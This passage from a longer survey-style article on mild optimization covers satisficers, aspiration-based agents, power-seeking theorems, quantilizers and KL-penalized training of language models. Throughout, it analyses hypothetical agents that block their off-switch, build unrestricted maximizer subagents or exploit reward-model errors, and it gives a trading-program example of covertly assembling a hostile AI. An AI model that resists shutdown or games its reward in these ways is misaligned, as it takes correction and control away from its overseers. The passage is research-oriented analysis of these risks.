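Sally wouldn't need the rewrite if she chose a whole strategy in advance, as McClennen's resolute chooser does. She could plan to refuse the 9 and stick to that plan. Armstrong concluded from this that a satisficer of whole strategies behaves like a maximizer in many situations, but this holds only when the target is so high that only the best strategy reaches it. With a target of 8.5, Sally could plan to take either prize.

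A rule against self-modification would not solve the problem, because the satisficer could still build a separate machine to gather resources for it. The machine might keep gathering them long after the satisficer had reached its target. Utility indifference failed because of the same subagent problem, and the cause is similar, since the agent evaluates the machine only by what it adds to expected utility. Armstrong thought it would be very tricky to write a rule against building "a maximiser or something similar".

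He had also tried requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on. He concluded that the agent would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the threshold, because without new information its estimate could never fall. A reader suggested giving the agent utility only if the number of paperclips falls within a narrow band. This gives the agent a reason not to build a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot, but the agent is then maximizing its chance of hitting the band, so it goes back to recounting. In 2015 Armstrong wrote several more posts on how to define and create a limited satisficer. GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* index lists them alongside later work on aspiration-based agents.

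### Aspirations with an upper limit

The aspiration-based agents of Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators are the most developed repair. In Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the user chooses some quantities to track and specifies which expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't try to maximize or minimize any of these quantities.

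The algorithm first works backwards from the end of the task to find which expected totals are still achievable in each situation. The agent then works forwards. At each step, it gives every action it might take a target that would be achievable after that action. It also chooses a probability for each action, so that the average of these targets, weighted by those probabilities, lies within its current target. Then it acts, sees what happens, and sets a new achievable target for its new situation. If the user's original request was achievable, the expected totals are guaranteed to meet it.

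When there is only one quantity, the agent can choose one action by any standard the designer likes. If this action would push the average too high or too low, the agent sometimes takes another action that pulls the average back.

Suppose the acceptable range in the button example is from 4 to 6. The expected total is 5 if the agent never blocks and 9 if it always does. Blocking with probability *p* gives an expected total of 5 + 4*p*, so the agent may block at most a quarter of the time. If the designer's standard favours leaving the button alone, the agent never blocks. An upper limit also answers the simplest form of Armstrong's argument, because handing the task to a maximizer would push the expected total above the range.

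However, the limit restricts only how much the agent achieves, not the means it uses. If the agent could block the button, it could also reach an expected total near 5 by then doing about half as much work. Dima and colleagues therefore propose further criteria for choosing among acceptable actions. One is to avoid situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. They quantify this as the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, that any policy could produce from that situation. Another is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximization. Instead, the agent would choose at random, with better-scoring actions more likely.

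The guarantee requires a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. It also covers only averages, so an agent with a target of 5 may get 0 half the time and 10 the other half unless it also tries to keep the variance low. These conditions are very different from those a machine would face in the open world, though in the paper's preliminary experiments, agents with a target for a single quantity learned to do something similar without being given a model.

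They also remark that choosing at random among adequate actions may itself be a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This seems wrong when nine of the adequate actions block a button and only one leaves it alone. The power-seeking theorems are about whether most adequate actions are typically harmless or, as in this example, harmful.

### Permuted rewards and copied options

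*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which has a reward. The paper defines the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here R is a reward function, and E_R is the average over a range of reward functions. V* is the total reward the best policy for R collects starting from state *s*, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

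For example, suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

These figures depend on which reward functions are averaged, and nobody knows which ones future designers will use. The theorems avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which reassign the same numbers among the states.

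Suppose a simplified game of Pac-Man has three possible endings: a ghost eats Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats a cherry, or Pac-Man eats an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. An optimal player dies in the two assignments where the ghost ending has the highest reward, and stays alive in the four where one of the fruit endings does.

The general argument relies on the idea that one set of options can contain a copy of another. The set {cherry, apple} contains a copy of {ghost}, because swapping the labels "ghost" and "cherry" turns {ghost} into {cherry}. The same swap turns any reward function that makes the ghost the best ending into one that makes the cherry the best, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Therefore, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many permutations of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller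 one.

Shutdown fits this pattern if the model represents it as a single state that the agent can never leave. The paper's main theorem is about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent usually has many other places where it could end up, and these contain copies of the shutdown state. So for any reward function, at least as many permutations favour ending up somewhere else as favour shutdown. The paper concludes that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. It also conjectures that agents which care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

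### Retargetability instead of optimality

The swapping argument does not require the agent to choose the best option. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision procedure with a parameter, such as a utility function, is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there is a single permutation that turns every parameter value for which the procedure favours A into one for which it favours B. If *n* different permutations do this and never produce the same result twice, then at least *n* times as many permuted parameters make the procedure favour B as make it favour A.

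The fruit endings contain two copies of the ghost ending, so *n* is 2 for Pac-Man. The table shows how likely three kinds of player are to keep Pac-Man alive. The satisficer has a threshold of 3. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually but not always picks the best.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
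|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximizer favours staying alive under four permutations and dying under two. The satisficer favours staying alive under two and is evenly split under the other four. The theorem holds for the satisficer because the number of permutations under which it favours staying alive, two, is at least twice the number under which it favours dying, zero. The paper's caption gives the share of permutations that strictly favour staying alive as two-thirds for every kind of player, but the satisficer's share is one-third by the paper's own numbers.

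Raising the threshold to 6 makes the satisficer choose the same outcome as the maximizer, because only the outcome worth 10 meets it. Lowering the threshold to 0 makes the satisficer choose at random among all three outcomes, so it stays alive two times in three, whatever its utility function.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimize expected utility, agents that draw several options at random and take the best, and quantilizers with a uniform base. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of some distribution of actions, and with a uniform base that distribution makes all options equally likely. A more general theorem covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. This includes an agent that accepts any expected utility between 4 and 6, so an upper limit alone does not exempt an aspiration-based agent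 from the theorem. The extra safety criteria can, because they depend on more than expected utility.

A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, since changing the utility function doesn't affect its choice. An agent that imitates what people do in a given situation is a more useful exception. It has no utility function to permute, and if people usually leave the button alone, it usually will too. A quantilizer with a non-uniform base distribution can be an exception for a similar reason, if that distribution is drawn from people who rarely do anything dangerous.

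An agent can also be too incompetent to be retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player can reach far more different final screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so a procedure that can bring about any final screen will leave the room under most utility functions. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave, so changing the reward for items in other rooms can't make it go there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm with much better exploration, can learn to reach those rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can train an agent for many tasks. They present this as speculation, but it is a plausible reason to think the theorem will matter more over time.

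The theorem also resolves the disagreement about random choice. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man that presses random keys soon dies, but one that chooses a random final screen and competently brings it about will usually have to stay alive for a long time first. Dima and colleagues are right about an agent that picks each small action at random, but a satisficer that picks at random among complete, competent plans is like the driver who picks a random destination.

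### What the count leaves out

Both papers count permutations, giving each equal weight. In the Pac-Man table, the average chance of staying alive is therefore two-thirds in every column, apart from rounding, because each ending has each utility equally often across the six permutations. Any player that looks only at utilities and always chooses something will have the same average, and so will one that picks an ending at random. The satisficer is thus exactly as likely to avoid shutdown as the maximizer, averaged over permutations. It accepts shutdown half the time under some utility functions where a maximizer never would, and avoids it half the time under others where a maximizer would always accept it.

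The only thing the average reflects about the player, too, is that it can bring about all three endings, two of which require staying alive. Predicting what a real machine will do requires knowing which utility functions are likely. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges this. It notes that some permutations are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

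*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this one of three objections to the 2021 theorem. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values, since his upbringing and his capacity to learn made them unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime but hardly changes the chance that he will commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an intelligent machine with reasonably good training.

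He supports this with a small test of the language model GPT-4o. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could therefore recognize what was wrong with the plan, which is evidence that it would not crudely misunderstand a goal. The test is weaker evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked about the morality of the next step.

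He also objects to how the theorem represents shutdown. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, and by the same theorem most permutations favour going there. If we believe this result, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might regard Dreamland as just another form of shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

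Pac-Man has the same problem. If we distinguish three ghosts by colour, there are three ways to die and two fruits. For any five different utilities, three-fifths of the permutations assign the highest one to a death, so most permutations now favour dying. Real goals probably do distinguish between fruits more than between ghosts, but a defender who replies this way is making an assumption about goals, which counting permutations was meant to avoid.

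Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. Avoiding shutdown is different from taking control of humanity, and having more power in the theorem's sense only means being better able to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. He is right, but the objection matters less for the shutdown problem than for arguments about catastrophe, because an agent that blocks its own off-switch is a failure even if it has no further aims.

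Turner also came to see the results differently. Reward changes a neural network's parameters during training, but Turner and Tadepalli note that this doesn't ensure the network will pursue reward in situations unlike its training. If it doesn't, a theorem about most reward functions can't be applied directly to trained agents. Turner later said that the 2021 paper made this mistake badly and that its focus on optimal policies was misleading. He thought the 2022 paper was more likely to apply to real training, and still found it informative about agents that decide based on outcomes. By then he was more interested in shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of learned influences that are active in different contexts. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since adapted the theorems to trained agents.

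### A defence that doesn't count permutations

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a better defence of the idea that power is useful for most goals, by comparing the sets of lotteries an agent can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a maximizer can never do worse there, and does better for some utility functions. Suppose the agent can also improve on every lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability in any direction. Then every maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set, and will run at least a small risk to get it.

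These results don't rely on relabelling outcomes, so Dreamland is no objection to them. They also apply to survival. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing, with roughly the same results as being off, so its options while running include the results of shutdown and much else. Tarsney admits that this argument is somewhat idealized. It fails in the button example because blocking the button reduces the agent's utility by 1, so an agent that blocks it and then does nothing is worse off than one that lets people shut it down.

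Tarsney also considers sets that contain a relabelled copy of another set rather than the set itself, as in the power-seeking theorems, and finds that the larger set need not be more attractive. Suppose one path leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. The other path offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 lottery is a relabelled copy of the first path's lottery, with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Because outcome 3 has the same chance in all three lotteries, an agent takes the first path if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second path if it prefers outcome 2. With a random utility function, the two preferences are equally likely.

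Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, so the options left open by one choice rarely include all those left open by another. Tarsney concludes that an agent's choices often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

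His proofs assume expected utility maximizers, and only part of the result carries over to satisficers. If the smaller set contains something good enough, so does the larger one, and a satisficer that picks at random between acceptable positions favors neither. If only the larger set contains something good enough, the satisficer takes it as surely as a maximizer would. So a modest target protects against power-seeking only when the agent can meet it without extra power.

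Simon's original satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, which has an advantage over choosing at random because the agent can be made to search in a fixed order. Suppose Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and always considers the ghost first. The ghost meets the threshold whenever its utility is 10 or 5, so Pac-Man dies under four of the six permutations, the reverse of what the theorem leads one to expect. The theorem doesn't apply because the choice now depends on the search order as well as on expected utility. In the button example, a satisficer with a threshold of 4 that first considers leaving the button alone will always leave it alone, as long as the chance of a press stays at or below 60 percent.

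## Quantilizers: sampling from the better part of trusted behaviour

A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options gives each of them the same weight. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that instead weights its options by how often a trusted source would take them. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often people take each action in the same situation, and picks at random from the best part of that distribution.

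MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's proposal, describes a machine that must make money on the stock market but whose utility function leaves out market crashes. A maximizer would cause a crash if that made the most money. Human traders hardly ever try to crash the market, so a quantilizer that samples from their behaviour would rarely try to either.

### The definition and the basic bound

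Let D(a) be the probability of an action *a* under the base distribution, U(a) its expected utility, and q a number greater than 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility and goes down the list from the best until their base probabilities add up to q. It discards everything below that cutoff and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1:

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is above the cutoff}\\ \text{the probability left over} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff}\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below the cutoff}\end{cases}$$

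A 0.1-quantilizer takes a random action from the top 10 percent of the base distribution. A 1-quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, a q-quantilizer approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely, and those below it are never chosen. The action at the cutoff keeps only the part of its probability that fits within q, so it becomes at most 1/q times as likely.

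Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), meaning harm that the utility function leaves out. If no hidden cost is negative, we can multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a) and add up over all actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know what the hidden costs are or which actions have them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

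### The button again

In the button example, blocking yields 9 and leaving the button alone yields 5. Suppose people block the button 1 percent of the time. Blocking then makes up the top 1 percent of the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer blocks with probability 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent. A 0.01-quantilizer always blocks. If people never block the button, no quantilizer does, however small q is.

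The 10 percent figure doesn't depend on the number of blocking methods the agent knows, provided people use those methods a combined 1 percent of the time. It also stays the same when a press becomes more likely, unless people would then block more often too. The satisficer with a threshold of 4 lacked both advantages. A quantilizer whose base makes all options equally likely loses the first advantage, which is why Turner and Tadepalli could extend their power-seeking result to it.

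Like a satisficer, a quantilizer does not always choose the option it ranks highest. It ranks blocking the button above leaving it alone, but still leaves it alone nine times in ten.

That makes the off-switch unreliable, and the agent gains little in return. Its expected utility rises from the base's 5.04 to 5.4, while blocking becomes ten times as common. Quantilizing works better when people fairly often do something that is both good and harmless. Suppose there is a third option, finishing an urgent job before the programmers decide whether to press the button, which yields 8 and leaves no time to block it. People do the urgent job 20 percent of the time, block the button 1 percent of the time, and otherwise do neither. Suppose also that blocking does 10 units of harm that the utility function leaves out.

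| q | Chance of blocking | Expected utility | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.64 | 0.1 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6.28 | 0.2 | 6.08 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 8.05 | 0.5 | 7.55 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.10 | 1 | 7.10 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 8.50 | 5 | 3.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.00 | 10 | −1.00 |

Here a 0.2-quantilizer does much better than people, and a 0.01-quantilizer does much worse. The designer can't know this in advance, because the last two columns depend on the hidden cost. The designer can see the expected utility, which keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

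### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more utility under the same limit on hidden cost. Suppose the expected hidden cost of a rule P must be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution D, for every possible cost function. Then P cannot give any action *a* a probability greater than D(a)/q. If it did, P would break the limit when *a* has a hidden cost of 1/D(a) and every other action has none. The expected cost under D would be 1, while under P it would be P(a)/D(a), which is more than 1/q.

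Every rule that keeps the limit must therefore cap the probability of each action at D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the most utility under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative and that their average under the base distribution is small. Within those limits, it assumes the worst possible costs. A research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) describes quantilizing as the optimal strategy against the worst cost function that still gives the average action little expected cost.

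This pessimism explains why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, a question from 2023 that LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists. Cutting it off would help in the example with the urgent job, where an agent that skipped the best 1 percent and sampled from the next 10 percent would always do the urgent job, for a true value of 8. But this works only because the harm happens to lie in the top 1 percent. If the urgent job were the harmful option, the agent would have given up utility and gained no protection. Taylor's theorem is meant for designers who don't know where the harm lies, and a designer who has good reason to think it is at the top should cut the top off.

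The theorem also shows that a quantilizer maximizes utility within the caps. It is still not an expected utility maximizer in the ordinary sense, because always taking the best action would break the caps if people rarely take that action. But because the agent ranks blocking the button first, the quantilizer blocks it exactly as often as the caps permit.

### When to quantilize and when to imitate

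The limit on a quantilizer's expected harm depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half has a hidden cost of 1,000, for reasons nobody understands, so that the average hidden cost is zero. If the best-looking 10 percent of actions all come from the harmful half, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 1,000 every time, even though the supposed limit, ten times the average cost, is zero. Taylor knew of this problem, and worried that butterfly effects might make many ordinary actions either very good or very bad in the long run.

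Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions. He splits the agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The base distribution comes from people's demonstrations of the task. Carey assumes that the average implicit reward of these demonstrations is at least some figure −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions for a task but must then get them right when demonstrating it.

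| What the implicit reward can be | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited benefits, unlimited losses | Quantilizing |
| Limited losses, unlimited benefits | Either maximizing or imitating |
| Unlimited benefits and losses | Imitating |

If there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its expected explicit reward minus k/q. In the second case, the demonstrations may have a good average because one of the actions that the quantilizer discards has a huge hidden benefit. Every action it still takes could then have the full hidden loss, so it would lose as much as a maximizer and get less explicit reward. In the third case, the loss on those actions has no limit, so any departure from imitation could be disastrous.

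Carey also points out that combining imitation with optimization doesn't automatically give an agent a quantilizer's protection. For example, an agent that always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of utility and resemblance to people may always choose something that people do one time in a million, making that action a million times as likely.

An off-switch seems to fit the first case, because it is hard to think of a large hidden benefit in blocking one. But the guarantee has to cover all of the agent's actions, including its other work. For an open-ended task with effects far into the future, it is hard to rule out large hidden benefits that people produce without knowing it.

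Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks where the explicit reward was a bad guide to the real goal:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach the finish quickly, but the explicit reward was for being far to the right. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to keep moving forward without falling, but the explicit reward was for leaning forward. The maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over.
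- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent used the trick.

People gave the demonstrations, with 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Neural networks learned to copy either all the demonstrations or only those with the highest explicit reward.

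The quantilizers had a better true score than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better than the plain imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q did about the same as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey nevertheless states in the abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks.

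The results don't match the theory either. The guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one environment with a limit on hidden benefits, but the quantilizer did best in Hopper, where people who leaned further forward also tended to do better at the real task. Carey notes that practice may fall short of the theorem because the agents had only a sample of the base distribution and the networks only approximated the behaviour they were copying. The experiments are small, but they suggest that the gain over imitation depends mostly on whether the explicit reward is a decent guide to real performance among the things people already do.

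### Many small steps

The bound covers one choice. An agent that faces the button every day and blocks it 10 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of blocking it at least once in a week, compared with 7 percent for people, which is still within the factor of ten. Taylor showed that if the hidden harm of a series of actions is the sum of the harms of each action, the total also stays within 1/q times the base's total.

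Quantilizing each step separately can be unsafe when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose blocking the button takes five steps, each of which people take one time in ten for innocent and unrelated reasons. People then complete all five one time in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately, and ranks each one above the alternatives because it predicts where the series leads, takes all five every time. This makes each step ten times as likely as it is among people, and the whole series 100,000 times as likely.

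Taylor gives the example of a trading program that buys or sells one Google share each minute. Its base distribution is a coin toss, so quantilizing can at most double the probability of either choice. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. The trades could together form the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would look normal on its own, even though coin tosses would almost never produce the whole sequence.

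The remedy is to quantilize whole plans, much as McClennen's resolute chooser settles on a plan in advance. A 0.1-quantilizer that picks a complete five-step plan completes the blocking series at most one time in 10,000. However, it selects from the top 10 percent only once for the entire plan, while the step-by-step agent does so five times. Over a long working life, one such selection adds very little to what people would have done anyway. A smaller q would make the agent more useful but also raise the limit on hidden cost.

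In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy published a version for tasks with many steps. It treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward function, and an efficient algorithm can find the best policy. It generalizes the case where the penalties for separate steps add up, so it is most useful where the trading example can't arise.

### Handing the job to a maximizer

Armstrong worried that satisficers could meet their target by building a maximizer. Taylor's answer, as MIRI summarizes it, is that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even though it is a good way to satisfice. If people hand their decisions to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000, even if the maximizer would best serve the quantilizer's utility function.

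This answer is better than any available to a satisficer because it doesn't require a definition of a maximizer. The bound applies to building one, whatever the designers call it. But it helps only if people rarely build them. Suppose the agent has to write software to run a factory, and 5 percent of human engineers would write a program that maximizes output whatever the consequences. If such programs rank highest, a 0.1-quantilizer writes such a program half the time, and a 0.05-quantilizer always does. Taylor's answer therefore becomes weaker as people get used to handing their work to powerful optimizing software.

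*Embedded Agency* notes that nothing in a quantilizer's rule favours keeping the quantilization algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. It ranks possible successors by expected utility, and among designs that people might plausibly produce, those that optimize harder will often rank higher. Taylor et al. remark that mild optimization would be a much simpler problem if researchers could first design systems that don't try to modify themselves or move their computation elsewhere.

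### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Another criticism is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with limited output. The LessWrong user itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. For example, a 0.001-quantilizer would be comparable to an optimizer limited to about 10 bits.

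One half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the base distribution gives a strategy with an n-bit description a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. The best strategy that n bits can describe then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so the top 2⁻ⁿ contains only this strategy and others at least as good.

The converse argument uses a fixed random-number generator to produce a long list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first such strategy will almost certainly appear within a few times 2ⁿ entries, and its position can be written in about n bits. An optimizer that outputs this number, with a short instruction to carry out the strategy at that position, can do something the quantilizer might have done.

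MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were generally dissatisfied with the idea, so itaibn0 regarded quantilizers as a failure too.

The mathematics seems sound, but the conclusion depends on a base that picks strategies at random. A commenter gave the example of a humanoid robot that makes coffee. Nearly all random motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small before the robot did anything useful. If people instead steered the robot with a joystick and succeeded about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer based on their attempts would do better than they do. It is equivalent to an imitation of those people plus a superintelligence that can output two bits, used only to select among things the people might have done. Two bits are harmless in that role, but getting coffee out of random movements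 would take hundreds of bits, which would not be harmless.

The equivalence is more useful as a measure of how little optimization a quantilizer adds. Selecting the top fraction q of a distribution provides log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, which is 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) considers building one the obvious way, by drawing about 1/q samples from the base distribution and returning the best. Ten bits then take about a thousand samples, and each further bit doubles that number. Jermyn doubts that this could compete with training a larger model for longer.

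Returning the best of ten samples gives the same protection as quantilizing, though it isn't quite the same method. An action can't be the best of ten unless it appears among them, so it becomes at most ten times as likely as it is in a single sample. In the original button example, such an agent blocks the button 9.6 percent of the time.

Jermyn concludes more broadly that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more capable. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't sample from a trusted distribution, for tasks where a small amount of selection is enough. Both points follow from the bound. A quantilizer is a large improvement over a maximizer, but in the worst case it can only leave hidden costs as likely as they were under its base distribution or make them more likely.

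### Choosing q and the base distribution

The theorems take q as given, so designers have to choose it by estimating how much hidden cost the base distribution already has and how much more they could tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it goes along. An alternative is to drop q and accept every action whose expected utility is within some percentage of the best. This avoids filling the selection with mediocre actions when good ones are rare. But in the button example, any margin below 44 percent leaves blocking as the only acceptable action.

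The base distribution is harder to choose, and Taylor et al. consider it the main problem with quantilizers, because a random action from the whole distribution has to be safe while a random action from its top 1 percent has to solve the task. These requirements conflict for any task that people can't already do at least occasionally. If one in a thousand of people's plans would work, a 0.001-quantilizer can find it, but no value of q helps if none would.

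"Human behaviour" can refer to many different distributions. A distribution over what one particular person would do in one particular situation may be so narrow that it leaves almost nothing to select from, while a broader one includes people nobody would want to imitate. The choice is especially difficult for the off-switch. If the base describes what people do when someone is about to switch *them* off, blocking may be the most common action, but if it describes people who operate a machine by remote control, they have little reason to interfere with the machine's button. If people in the base block one time in a million, even a 0.001-quantilizer blocks at most one time in a thousand, but if they block one time in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer blocks every time.

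## Policies kept close to an imitation of people

The base distribution is the hardest part of a quantilizer to choose, but developers of language models already have a candidate. They first train a model to predict human text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling from its predictions gives an imitation of the people who wrote the text. They then train the model further by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward often comes from another model, trained to score answers using people's comparisons between pairs of answers.

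That reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained only to score well may exploit them. A common countermeasure is to penalize the policy for departing from the predictor. In the version that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximizes

$$E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)$$

Here π is the policy in training, *r* is its reward, and D is the predictor, often after further training on example answers. The weight β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset each unit of departure from D.

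### The cost of an unlikely action

KL divergence is the measure of departure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,D)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}$$

It takes the logarithm of how many times as likely each action is under the policy as under the predictor, then averages these logarithms, weighting each action by how often the policy takes it. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. If the policy always takes an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 0.01, the action is 100 times as likely under the policy, and the penalty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the policy even occasionally takes an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 0, the penalty is infinite, and no reward can offset it.

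Expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, but the penalty is not, so the best policy usually randomizes. It multiplies the predictor's probability for each action by 2 to the power U(a)/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the button example, where blocking yields 9 and leaving the button alone yields 5, suppose the predictor blocks 1 percent of the time:

| Penalty per bit (β) | Chance of blocking |
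|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% |

This agent resembles a q-quantilizer, which also shifts a trusted distribution towards higher utility and never departs from it by more than log₂(1/q) bits.

But a policy within that many bits of its base can be much more dangerous than a quantilizer, because KL divergence limits only an average, while the quantilizer's 1/q cap applies to every action. Suppose people take some action one time in a billion. A policy that takes it one time in ten, and otherwise behaves as people do, has a divergence of only about 2.5 bits from human behavior, even though it takes the action 100 million times as often. A quantilizer with the same divergence could take it at most six times as often as people do.

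This gap matters when the reward has rare but enormous errors. If a mistake gives that one-in-a-billion action a score of a million, the policy averages about 100,000 while doing nothing more useful than people do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are not very rare, some policies close to the base get arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true utility. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the penalized policy gains true utility. Selecting for high reward, which is roughly what a quantilizer does, also brings no gain in the heavy-tailed case, so the quantilizer's advantage is that it limits harm.

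### Why an imitator is a weak anchor

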